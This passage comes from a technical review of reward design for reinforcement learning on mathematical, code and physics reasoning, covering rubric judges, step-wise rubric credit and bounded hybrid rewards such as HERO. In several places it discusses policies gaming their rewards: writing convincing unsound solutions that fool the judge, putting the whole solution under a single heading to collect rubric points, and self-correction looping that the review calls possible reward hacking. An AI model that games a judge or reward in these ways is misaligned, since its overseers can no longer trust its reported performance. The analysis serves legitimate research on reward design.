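$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{Gemini}}|}{10}$$

The resulting judge is small enough to run throughout training. It reads the problem, the marking scheme and the solution, then writes an analysis and gives the whole solution one mark. That mark divided by 10 is the policy's reward.

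This judge is useful but far from reliable. Yuan and colleagues measured how well it spots solutions that have correct final answers but unsound reasoning. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are unsound with the share of unsound solutions that the judge flags. The judge scored 0.693, compared with 0.549 for an untrained Qwen3-4B that was given the error types but no marking scheme. Of the solutions the trained judge gave 10 points, 17.6% were unsound.

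### The comparison with an answer check

The policy was also Qwen3-4B-Base. Yuan and colleagues trained it on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization, once with an answer check and once with the rubric judge, and kept every other setting the same. They did not match the two runs for computation.

They tested both models on four mathematics benchmarks using ordinary Pass@N and a stricter version, Verified Pass@N, which counts a solution only if its answer is right and Gemini also finds its reasoning sound. The standard estimate of either measure for one problem is

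$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - \binom{n-c}{N} \bigg/ \binom{n}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled solutions, here $2N$, and $c$ is the number that count as successes.

The rubric-trained model led on all four benchmarks at every $N$, on both measures. Its lead on ordinary Pass@N can be used to judge capability, because that measure depends only on the answer key. At $N = 1$, the recovered share was therefore above 1, provided that training with the answer check improved the starting model at all. The same trends appeared with an 8-billion-parameter policy and on the full versions of two benchmarks that the main test had sampled.

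The rubric's lead was larger when only sound solutions counted, and it grew with $N$, the number of attempts per problem, so a user who asks once will see a much smaller difference. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% after training with the answer check and 62.6% after training with the rubric. With 30 problems on the examination, that is 8 problems compared with nearly 19, given 1,024 attempts at each.

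The types of error changed too:

| Type of error | Trained with answer check | Trained with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless slips to longer, more explicit solutions, which offer more places to make a mistake. In their example, the rubric-trained model answers the problem about the moving point. It works out that two rounds cancel, correctly concludes that six rounds change nothing, and then miscalculates a coordinate while checking its result. The solution counts as unsound, although its argument is complete before the slip.

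### Objections to the comparison

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks for the judge and then decided which test solutions were sound. A policy trained to meet Gemini's criteria might therefore do well on Verified Pass@N without reasoning any better. To address this concern, Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with human labels for 859 solutions with correct answers. The judgments matched the labels for 88.1% of the solutions, and Gemini's F1 score for recognizing sound solutions was 0.90. Gemini rejected 295 of the 304 solutions that people labeled unsound, but also 93 of the 555 that they labeled sound.

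These errors did not favor the rubric-trained model. Gemini wrongly rejected about 17% of that model's sound solutions and 16% of the other model's, and wrongly accepted 1 of 153 unsound solutions from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the other. The exact Verified Pass@1024 scores are less certain, because a problem counts as solved if Gemini wrongly accepts even one of many attempts. If Gemini accepts each unsound solution with an independent probability of 3%, it has a 78% chance of accepting at least one out of 50.

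The improvement in reasoning also looks smaller in the human labels than in the table of errors. People found unsound reasoning in 152 of the answer-check model's 403 correct answers (37.7%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33.5%). If the solutions are independent, the difference of 4.2 points has a standard error of 3.3, so it could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model had more sound solutions, 304 against 251, and almost the same number of unsound ones. If both models made the same number of attempts, as the design suggests, the rubric mainly helped the model solve more problems, and its correct answers were only slightly more likely to have sound reasoning.

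The contrast may arise partly because the table leaves out unsound solutions to which Gemini had given full marks. Yuan and colleagues excluded them because a rubric reward cannot correct errors that the rubric does not detect. But a policy that had learned to write convincing unsound solutions would produce the kind of cases they excluded.

Gemini's marking is also easier to trust on some solutions than on others. In a manual check of 1,320 of its marks, Yuan and colleagues found 12 too high and 7 too low. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares model judges with expert markers on students' work. It describes a Gemini judge that gave full marks to a solution that had the correct area but lacked several steps the rubric required. The judge had filled in the missing algebra from the correct result, a mistake that rubric rewards are meant to prevent.

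The method also still needs answer keys. Yuan and colleagues drew 10,000 problems and removed those on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference, which left the 9,000 used for training. Both policies trained on the same problems, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about problems that have no known answer or that Gemini cannot solve. Yuan and colleagues list this dependence on a strong model as a limitation, along with their use of a judge that stays fixed while the policy changes.

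The most serious gap is the lack of a control run in which Gemini marked solutions without marking schemes and a small judge trained on those marks supplied the reward. The rubric run differed from the answer-check run in three ways: it penalized unsound reasoning, its reward could take eleven values instead of two, and it drew on the judgment of a much stronger model. The run with the untrained 4B judge does not separate these effects, because that judge had neither the marking schemes nor the training on Gemini's marks. Dash and colleagues found that, for instructions a program can check, a capable judge did about as well without a checklist as with one, and the same might be true of marking schemes here.

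### Whether answer checks already favor sound reasoning

An answer check may reward sound reasoning indirectly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does, because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout's reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer if it is, and $\beta$ the chance if it is not. In a large GRPO group with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

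$$\bar{A}_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 30% of rollouts are sound, and that sound rollouts reach the right answer 90% of the time ($\alpha$) and unsound ones 20% of the time ($\beta$). The average advantage is then about +1.00 for sound rollouts and −0.43 for unsound ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common on average. However, an unsound rollout that reaches the right answer gets +1.20, the same as a sound one that does. The difference between the averages also shrinks to zero as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$, which happens when the model can recall or easily guess the answer. Miracle steps are therefore the errors that checking the answer is least likely to remove.

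Wen and colleagues support the argument with CoT-Pass@K, a measure much like Verified Pass@N (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with an answer check. On ordinary Pass@K, the untrained model caught up as $K$ grew. On CoT-Pass@K, which counts only sound solutions, the trained model stayed ahead up to $K = 1024$ on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same examination. The effect was weaker on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on a fifth benchmark with many physics problems.

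This evidence depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) audited that judge and two larger ones. They damaged 720 correct solutions with simple text edits and recorded how often each judge still approved the reasoning.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Original 8B judge |
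|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A single changed number might pass as a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used it. The approvals in the last two rows are harder to excuse. Replacing the right answer throughout damages more of the reasoning than changing it once at the end, yet the two larger judges approved the full replacement more often, because they were mostly checking whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. The original judge approved most wrong answers of either kind, so the lead that Wen and colleagues measured is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was sound, although they confirmed some of the rejections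 by hand.

The audit casts less doubt on the work of Yuan and colleagues, who compared their judge with people on errors that models had actually made. But Taşaltı and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and others in which even frontier models, used as judges, rated as flawless up to half of the solutions with correct answers but invalid reasoning.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

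A solution can be sound on paper and still have no influence on the model's answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured that influence by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer. If $p_k$ is the probability of its original answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

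$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A value near 0 means that the model was already as committed to its answer before reasoning as after it. A second measure, sufficiency, asks whether another model (GPT-4o-mini) reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together, after a program has deleted the stated answer.

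Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics tasks, using answer checks as the reward. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. On the others, the model that reasoned was 18 percentage points more accurate. The results for mathematics were better than these totals suggest. The eight tasks they studied more closely because both measures were near 0 were mostly about algorithms and logic, and included rotating matrices and small sudokus. On advanced geometry, causal importance rose.

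The fault is also fairly easy to correct. On those eight tasks, fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations before reinforcement learning raised final causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the answer-check reward also improved both without reducing accuracy. *CRoS* (2026) similarly rewards a model when scrambling its reasoning steps changes the probability of its answer.

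Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combined a rubric with a direct test of usefulness. Their policy writes only the reasoning, and a frozen model reads it and produces the answer or program. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,s\,u$$

where $V$ is the answer check's verdict on the result, $s$ is a quality score from a model trained on rubric marks, and $u$ is how much the reasoning raises the frozen model's success rate over having no reasoning. Polished reasoning that doesn't help earns nothing from the second term, and if it does harm, a high quality score makes the penalty larger.

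Across three policies, this reward beat the answer check alone by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points in mathematics and 2.0 to 2.6 in code. The rubric accounts for only part of the gain, because $u$ comes from repeated answer checks, which provide information that a single check does not.

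## Adding rubric items to an answer check: a gain in mathematics, none in physics

Developers who have an answer key have little reason to stop using it, so in mathematics a rubric matters mostly for what it can add to the answer check. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues gave each step of a mathematics solution its own rubric score, and the policy became more accurate than with the answer check alone. However, in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) scored physics solutions on four general criteria and found no gain in accuracy.

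### A separate score for each reasoning step

GRPO normally applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so it rewards the bad steps of a successful solution and penalizes the good steps of a failed one. Xie and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a language model check every step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. The model judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% of the steps right in solutions with the wrong answer.

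Their remedy needs a detailed rubric for each problem. GPT-5 solved each of about 16,000 training problems several times, and an answer check sorted the attempts into right and wrong. GPT-5 then compared the two groups, with the correct answer in view, and wrote seven or eight items per problem. One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. Besides an item for the final answer, its rubric contains:

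- three key steps: multiplying the equations, expanding the product correctly, and subtracting the 2;
- one pitfall: losing the 2 in the expansion;
- one bonus: finding the result without solving for x and y.

The policy writes its solution under numbered headings. The judge, a 20-billion-parameter model, decides whether each item applies and names the reasoning step it concerns. The key steps are worth 0.8 points in total and the bonuses 1 point, while the pitfalls can cost 1 point. The advantage for the tokens in step $k$ of rollout $i$ is then

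$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(d_k)}{\mathrm{std}(d_k)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the outcome reward, which weights the correct answer at 0.9 and the required format at 0.1. The term $d_{i,k}$ is the sum of the rubric points for that step. Xie and colleagues call this a decoupled advantage because it normalizes the two parts separately before adding them.

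Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the example problem. Rollouts A and B are correct. Rollout C expands the product correctly but adds the 2 instead of subtracting it, and answers 14. Rollout D omits the 2 and answers 12. Leaving the bonus aside, each key step is worth 0.8/3, or about 0.27 points.

| Rollout | Outcome part | Step 1: multiply | Step 2: expand | Step 3: subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
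| A and B | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.58 | +2.00 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.42 | −2.00 |
| D | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.73 | −2.00 |

All four rollouts multiply the equations, so the rubric adds nothing to the first step. In the second step, A, B and C earn 0.27 points and D loses 1 point. After normalization, this adds 0.58 to the advantages of A, B and C and subtracts 1.73 from D's, so D's mistake in that step gets the largest penalty in the table. The rubric makes the negative advantage of C's correct expansion smaller but doesn't remove it, and C's correct first step also still has a negative advantage.

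The normalization is essential. When Xie and colleagues left it out of the rubric part, the policy kept getting points for items that every rollout satisfied. It learned to put its whole solution under a single heading, and its average accuracy fell to 56.76%, barely above its starting point.

However, the normalization compares steps by number, so it compares step 2 of two rollouts even if one expands the product there and the other restates the problem. The judge also has to assign each item to the right step, and it agreed with human annotators on the step for 80.7% of items.

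The formula adds the rubric part directly to the total advantage, so training can still reward a policy for fooling the judge. In a group of eight rollouts with four right answers, a wrong rollout that alone satisfies the rubric items for a step gets −1.00 for its outcome and +2.65 for that step. Xie and colleagues argue that a rollout cannot raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because rubric scores never enter the average for the outcome part. But separate averages only stop a noisy rubric from distorting the outcome part.

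### Results in mathematics and code

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.40% | 54.63% |
| Answer check, GRPO | 58.54% | 61.65% |
| Answer check, DAPO | 67.26% | 72.31% |
| One rubric score per response | 68.96% | 73.06% |
| Rubric scores for each step | 72.53% | 75.81% |

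The step-wise method uses the settings of DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, so the DAPO row is the right baseline. Step-wise scores added 5.3 points over that row for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger. The gain over plain GRPO is about 14 points for both models, but most of it comes from algorithm improvements unrelated to rubrics. The comparison also does not match the methods on computation.

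The one-score arm's result is harder to interpret because the paper does not state the formula for the score. The method is named after *Rubrics as Rewards*, whose original version trained on rubric scores alone. But elsewhere Xie and colleagues describe a score in this style as combining correctness and rubric satisfaction, and every rubric has an item for the final answer, so the one-score arm almost certainly rewarded correct answers too. It used the same rubrics and judge as the step-wise arm, yet it beat the answer check by only 1.7 points for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger.

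This suggests that the gain comes mainly from where credit is placed. Another variant supports this. It merged correctness and rubric satisfaction into one score, but applied it only to the steps that the judge had linked to rubric items. It reached 72.06%, less than half a point below the full method, and did better than the full method on three of the six benchmarks. There is therefore little evidence for the decoupled advantage, which the paper presents as one of its three main ideas.

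The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, but its additional experiments give some indication. DAPO averaged 67.26% with the numbered headings and 67.85% without them, although scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to 3 points. With two other judges, the step-wise method reached 70.86% and 71.00% and led the single score by about 2 points, compared with 3.6 points with the judge used in the main experiment.

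The experiments with partial rubrics are more reassuring. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison using the key steps, the pitfalls and the bonuses alone, and the step-wise method scored higher each time, by 2.9, 4.3 and 2.9 points respectively. A difference that recurs across four sets of runs, including the original comparison, is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result for bonuses is also puzzling. About a third of the problems have no bonus item, and in a sample of 100 training responses, the correct ones satisfied only 12.5% of the bonus items and the wrong ones satisfied none. Such a rubric seldom distinguishes one rollout from another, yet training with it produced most of the full gain, bringing the policy to 70.89%. Perhaps normalization turns rare verdicts into large and useful updates. Some of the gain may also have little to do with the content of the items. A run with the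 judge's verdicts shuffled among rollouts would help settle this, but the paper does not include one.

Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to the length of the solutions. Across the six benchmarks, the smaller model's improvement over the single score correlated strongly with the average number of reasoning steps (r = 0.91). That model did not improve on Minerva Math, which has the shortest solutions. The larger model does not fit this pattern. It improved by 6.6 points on Minerva Math and 7.4 on OlympiadBench, and by less than 1 point on each of the other four. The method may help for different reasons at the two sizes, or the correlation across six benchmarks may be a coincidence.

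In code, the gain nearly disappears. Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure on 12,000 programming problems, with unit tests as the answer check:

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench v6 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.93% | 80.49% | 68.78% | 12.59% |
| Unit tests, DAPO | 40.07% | 87.80% | 77.25% | 30.69% |
| One rubric score per response | 40.93% | 87.80% | 75.13% | 29.52% |
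| Rubric scores for each step | 41.93% | 87.98% | 76.60% | 30.72% |

Adding step-wise scores to the unit tests raised the average across the four benchmarks by about 0.4 points, while adding the single score lowered it by 0.6. Both differences are small enough to be noise. The step-wise method beat the single score on all four benchmarks, but in code most of that advantage came from the single score's losses.

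### Self-correction looping

Part of the gain in mathematics comes from more solutions reaching an answer. On one geometry problem, the policy trained with a single score reconsidered its setup 34 times over about 31,000 characters and ran out of space before answering. The step-wise policy solved the problem in four steps and about 6,600 characters.

Xie and colleagues call this failure self-correction looping. They counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeated its step headings, or had more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. On 960 responses to the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 48.1% looped with the single score and 26.5% with step-wise scores. Responses that did not loop were about equally accurate under the two rewards, at 53.4% and 52.8%. The step-wise policy therefore did better on this examination because it looped less often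 and reached the right answer more often when it did loop (42.5% against 24.2%).

The paper describes looping as reward hacking, on the theory that a rubric score rewards visible effort such as checking one's work. This explanation is plausible, but the measurements do not establish it. The untrained model looped even more, in 56.8% of responses. Its loops differed, since it averaged fewer than one self-correcting phrase per response, compared with 25.4 after training with the single score and 14.8 after step-wise training. Training clearly increased self-correction, but the analysis does not include a policy trained only with the answer check, which may have the same effect. It therefore cannot show that the rubric was responsible.

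The step-wise policy also made fewer errors in its reasoning. Each policy attempted the 30 examination problems once, and a model judged 85.2% of the step-wise policy's steps correct, compared with 80.8% for the single-score policy. None of the step-wise policy's 14 correct solutions contained a faulty step, while 2 of the single-score policy's 12 did. These counts are too small to show that step-wise scores prevent the policy from reaching right answers through faulty steps.

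### Four general criteria for physics

Lilienthal and colleagues trained two vision-language models, which read images as well as text: Gemma 4 E2B and the 7-billion-parameter Molmo2-O. They used 2,016 open-ended problems from PhyX, a physics benchmark in which each image contains information needed to solve the problem.

One reward combined the required format with the accuracy of the final answer. Numbers, units and verbal answers are hard to compare by program, so language-model judges decided whether the answer matched the reference. The baseline therefore relies on a judge with an answer key rather than a programmatic check. This is probably a close substitute, because the same judge model agreed with a second one, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 97.7% of test answers. The researchers based the final scores on Claude's verdicts, which were not used in training.

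The other reward was a rubric with the same criteria for every problem. Correctness had a weight of 0.50, the right physical principle 0.15, the quality of the reasoning 0.15, the right unit 0.10 and the format 0.08, with small penalties for long responses and missing answers. A response with a wrong answer could therefore earn about 0.4 if it named the right principle, reasoned partly correctly, gave the right unit and followed the format.

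The table gives accuracy over PhyX and two other collections of physics questions, as the mean and standard deviation of the three best runs for each reward:

| Training reward | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo2-O-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.6% ± 0.4 | 8.2% ± 0.6 |
| Format only | 10.1% ± 4.5 | 6.1% ± 0.5 |
| Format and accuracy | 20.9% ± 2.5 | 10.7% ± 2.3 |
| Rubric | 20.0% ± 2.6 | 5.8% ± 5.1 |

The untrained models are a poor baseline for measuring gains because they were told to give only the final answer, while the policies trained with GRPO could reason first. The format-only row, where the model could also reason, is a better baseline for judging the effect of the other rewards.

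For Gemma 4, the rubric and the accuracy reward performed about equally well. The difference of 0.9 points has a standard error of about 2, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. For Molmo2, the rubric did worse, and its results varied widely between runs. The means and spreads on all three collections are what one would expect if one run had collapsed to nearly zero and the other two had averaged about 8.7%. Those two runs would still be slightly below the average for the accuracy reward, though well within the variation between runs. The reward was also not the only difference between the two conditions, because only the models trained with the rubric had to state a principle and a unit in separate fields.

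The lack of a gain is striking because the rubric largely solved the problem of silent groups, in which every answer gets the same score. Lilienthal and colleagues recalculated the rewards from their training records and found that with correctness alone, only 28% of Molmo2's groups and 39% of Gemma's would have had any spread in their scores. With the full rubric, 89% and 95% did. The policy received many more updates, but they mostly trained it to do something other than get the answer right.

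During training, Molmo2's average score for the principle rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and its score for the unit from 0.70 to 0.86, while its correctness stayed near 0.06 out of 1. Gemma's score for the unit rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but its correctness fell from 0.26 to 0.14. These averages cover only responses in the required format, so a change in which responses qualified may account for part of the fall. Still, neither record shows that the extra criteria led to more correct answers.

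Correctness was the largest source of variation in the rewards, but it did not determine the updates by itself. When the researchers dropped it and recalculated the advantages from the principle, unit and reasoning scores, the new advantages correlated at 0.93 and 0.92 with those from the full rubric. Training would have updated the policies in almost the same direction without the correctness item.

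### What could explain the difference

The contrast between mathematics and physics is much smaller when rubrics of the same design are compared. The physics rubric gave each response a single score. In mathematics, adding a single score to the answer check gained only 1.7 and 0.75 points, and in code it gained nothing. The large gain in mathematics came from step-wise credit, which Lilienthal and colleagues did not try.

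Another possible explanation is that the mathematics items were better signs of a right answer. They name specific steps in each problem, whereas a physics response can earn the point for identifying the right principle and still misread the diagram or miscalculate. Only 19% of Gemma's responses that earned this point were correct, and only 8% of Molmo2's. Within groups, scores for the principle and the unit correlated with correctness at only 0.24 to 0.42. Late in training, more than 80% of responses satisfied each of these two items, which left little to learn from either.

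In mathematics, Xie and colleagues found that correct solutions completed 74.2% of the key steps and wrong ones 24.7%, a correlation of 0.62 between key steps and correctness. In physics, reasoning quality correlated with correctness at least as strongly, at 0.64 for Molmo2 and 0.72 for Gemma, but adding it to the reward did not help. Pitfalls and bonuses in mathematics had correlations of only about 0.3 in absolute value, yet adding either one alone produced a gain when the scores were step-wise. The strength of the correlation therefore cannot fully explain why rubric items helped in mathematics but not in physics.

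The two sets of figures also measure different things, because the physics correlations compare rollouts for the same problem, as GRPO does, while the mathematics correlations pool solutions to different problems. The mathematics correlations therefore partly reflect problem difficulty, since a policy is more likely both to complete the key steps and to find the answer when the problem is easy. The physics correlations are flawed too, because a single judge call produced all four scores, and a judge that has found an answer wrong may also mark down the reasoning.

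Extra criteria can also weaken the reward for being right. *Physics-R1* (2026), another project on visual physics problems, recommends a plain right-or-wrong reward over a five-part version, partly for this reason. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and points that vary independently of correctness increase it, so the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers shrinks.

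Points for format, units and similar features can shrink the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. If one rollout in eight is right and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance is 1/8 × 7/8, or 0.109, and the gap is 1/√0.109, or 3.02. Suppose the reward also includes up to 0.45 points for these features, the amount in the five-part reward. If these points are unrelated to correctness and vary as much as they can, they add 0.051 to the variance, and the average gap falls by 17% to 1/√0.16, or 2.50. If half the rollouts are right, the gap falls by only 9%. *Physics-R1* also warns that in groups where every rollout is wrong, the policy learns to write well-formatted mathematics without solving the physics.

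This dilution would do more harm in the physics experiment than in the mathematics one. Judges marked only 7% of Molmo2's responses and 17% of Gemma's as even partly correct during training, whereas Qwen3-8B solved about 39% of a sample of its training problems before training began. The physics rubric also reduced the weight of correctness to one half. The step-wise method keeps the outcome part at full strength, but the good result with a merged score suggests that this mattered little in mathematics. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) adds the rubric score to the outcome reward instead of taking weight from it, and its detailed criteria cover how a response sets up the physics and carries out the calculation.

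The mathematics policy also had help from GPT-5, a much stronger model. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics using the answers and information about which approaches had succeeded, so the rubrics outlined a solution to every training problem. The physics judge received the reference answer, the correct unit and the general area of physics, which reveal much less about how to solve the problem. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from GPT-5's knowledge reaching the policy through the judge.

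That knowledge was not sufficient, since the single-score arm had the same rubrics and gained little. It may not be necessary either. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the policy proposed its own rubrics and trained on them without an outcome reward. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily, while a control run with random scores did not improve and dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. *AutoRubric*, a visual reasoning method that shares its name with the study of judges mentioned earlier, also derives its rubrics from the trained model's own solutions. A language model compares several solutions to the same problem and turns the steps they share into criteria.

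Logic problems allow a test without a teacher, because a theorem prover can check each step. *Rubric as Reward* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the correctness of the answer, the validity of the steps and the format. Scoring these as separate criteria, instead of combining the same checks into one composite score, raised accuracy from 45.2% to 51.8%. The test had only 166 problems, so the gain was 11 problems. This is weak evidence that the structure of a reward can matter even when its information stays the same.

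None of these experiments shows how much of the 5.3-point gain in mathematics depended on GPT-5. Two more runs would help answer this. The first would use step-wise scores from rubrics that Qwen3-8B wrote itself. The second would fine-tune Qwen3-8B on GPT-5's correct solutions and then train it with the answer check alone. If the second run matched the step-wise method, the rubric would be one of several ways to learn from a stronger model.

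## Designs that combine programmatic checks with rubric items

In the physics experiment, a wrong answer could still earn about 0.4 of the reward because the rubric just added up the points from its items. Some hybrid rewards are stricter and either keep the graded score within bounds set by the answer check or use it only when the check gives no signal. Others score each criterion or task with whichever method suits it.

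### Addition, bounding and gating on the same four solutions

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to one problem, and two of them are right. An answer check gives each solution a verdict $V$ of 1 or 0, and a judge gives its explanation a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Addition sets the reward to

$$R = wV + (1-w)s$$

where $w$ is the weight of the answer check. Bounding puts wrong answers in a narrow range around 0 and right answers in a narrow range around 1, so the explanation affects only the position within the range. Gating uses the verdict alone as long as the group contains both right and wrong answers. The table shows the advantages under each rule, with bounds of 0.05 on either side.

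| Solution | Explanation | Addition, w = 0.3 | Addition, w = 0.5 | Bounding | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well explained | 0.8 | +1.24 | +1.31 | +1.09 | +1.00 |
| Right, badly explained | 0.2 | −0.21 | +0.33 | +0.90 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, well explained | 0.9 | +0.45 | −0.16 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, badly explained | 0.1 | −1.49 | −1.47 | −1.09 | −1.00 |

One way to combine the two is to add a programmatic correctness check, scored 0 or 1 and weighted $w$, to a rubric score for explanation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is weighted $1-w$. If $w$ is 0.3, training on this sum can make a well-explained wrong answer more probable and a badly explained right answer less probable. A right answer outscores a wrong one only if $w/(1-w)$ is greater than the wrong answer's explanation score minus the right answer's. That difference is at most 1, so any $w$ above 0.5 ensures that a right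 answer always scores higher.

It is less clear how much reward a correct but badly explained answer should get. If the answer was a lucky guess, bounding and gating give it far too much reward. In *AutoGym* (2026), a system that generates training tasks for agents, a judge reduces the reward for a right outcome reached by a weak process and gives partial credit for a sound process with a wrong outcome.

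When every answer is wrong, as happens on the hardest problems, all three rules train the policy on the explanation score alone, provided the gate falls back on that score. For example, if two wrong solutions with explanation scores of 0.5 replace the two right ones, the well-explained wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.41 under all three rules. The advantages match because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels both the weight and the width of the bounds.

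### Bounding: HERO

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) introduced a bounded reward under the name HERO. Its graded part is a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, and not a rubric, although a rubric score could take its place in the formula. HERO first separates the rollouts that pass the answer check from those that fail. Within each of these two sets, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If $u$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

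$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the check rejects the answer} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the check accepts it} \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers score between 0.95 and 1.05. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and 0.1 for the rest.

Researchers briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on one of three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. The first set had answers that a program could easily check, the second had answers that were hard to check this way, and the third mixed the two. The table gives average accuracy on two tests with hard-to-check answers, where GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer. The fine-tuned model scored 47.1% before reinforcement learning.

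| Training reward | Easily checked problems | Hard-to-check problems | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 54.6% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Answer check alone | 57.1% | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| General Reasoner, a 1.5B model as checker | 58.4% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as checker | 62.5% | 54.5% | 63.3% |
| HERO | 66.3% | 56.5% | 64.1% |

HERO led in every column, but its lead over the answer check was smallest after training on hard-to-check problems, the kind a more flexible reward is meant for. After that training, HERO scored 56.5%, against 54.0% and 54.5% for the two model-based checkers. These leads could be due to chance, because the tests have 250 and about 750 problems, which gives the difference between two such averages a standard error of about 2.5 points. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for HERO's 9.2-point lead over the answer check after training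 on easily checked problems.

Errors in the answer check may explain the smaller gain. On a sample of hard-to-check problems, the check accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of right ones. When a group also contains accepted answers, HERO keeps the reward for a wrongly rejected answer near 0, however highly the reward model rates it. With a lenient threshold, the reward model would have accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

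The two sets of problems also differ in more than answer format. Tao and colleagues sorted problems by whether a generated solution passed the check, so the hard-to-check set probably includes problems that the model got wrong.

On four tests with easily checked answers, HERO scored 62.0% after training on easily checked problems, compared with 58.3% for training with the check alone. After training on the hard-to-check set, HERO scored 56.8%, the reward model alone 55.1%, and the check alone 47.4%, slightly below the 48.2% scored before training. With that training set, most of HERO's advantage over the check therefore came from using a reward model. HERO also led on average with a weaker policy, OctoThinker-8B, which did best after training on the hard-to-check set.

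Most of the benefit came from grading the wrong answers. Giving graded scores only to rejected answers already produced 61.4% accuracy on the easily checked tests. This fits how GRPO works, since grading wrong answers provides a signal on problems the policy never solves.

Tao and colleagues also tried simply adding the reward model's score to the answer check, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check. Accuracy on the easily checked tests was 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%, no real improvement over the check alone. They conclude that unconstrained scores make the reward noisy. But the poor result at a weight of 0.9, where the check ought to dominate, suggests a problem of scale. In runs with the reward model alone, its average score climbed past 30 while accuracy collapsed, and they do not say whether they rescaled the scores before adding them. Without rescaling, a ten-point difference in the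 reward model's score would outweigh the check even at 0.9. The experiment shows that bounding the scores beat this version of addition, which may have been poorly scaled.

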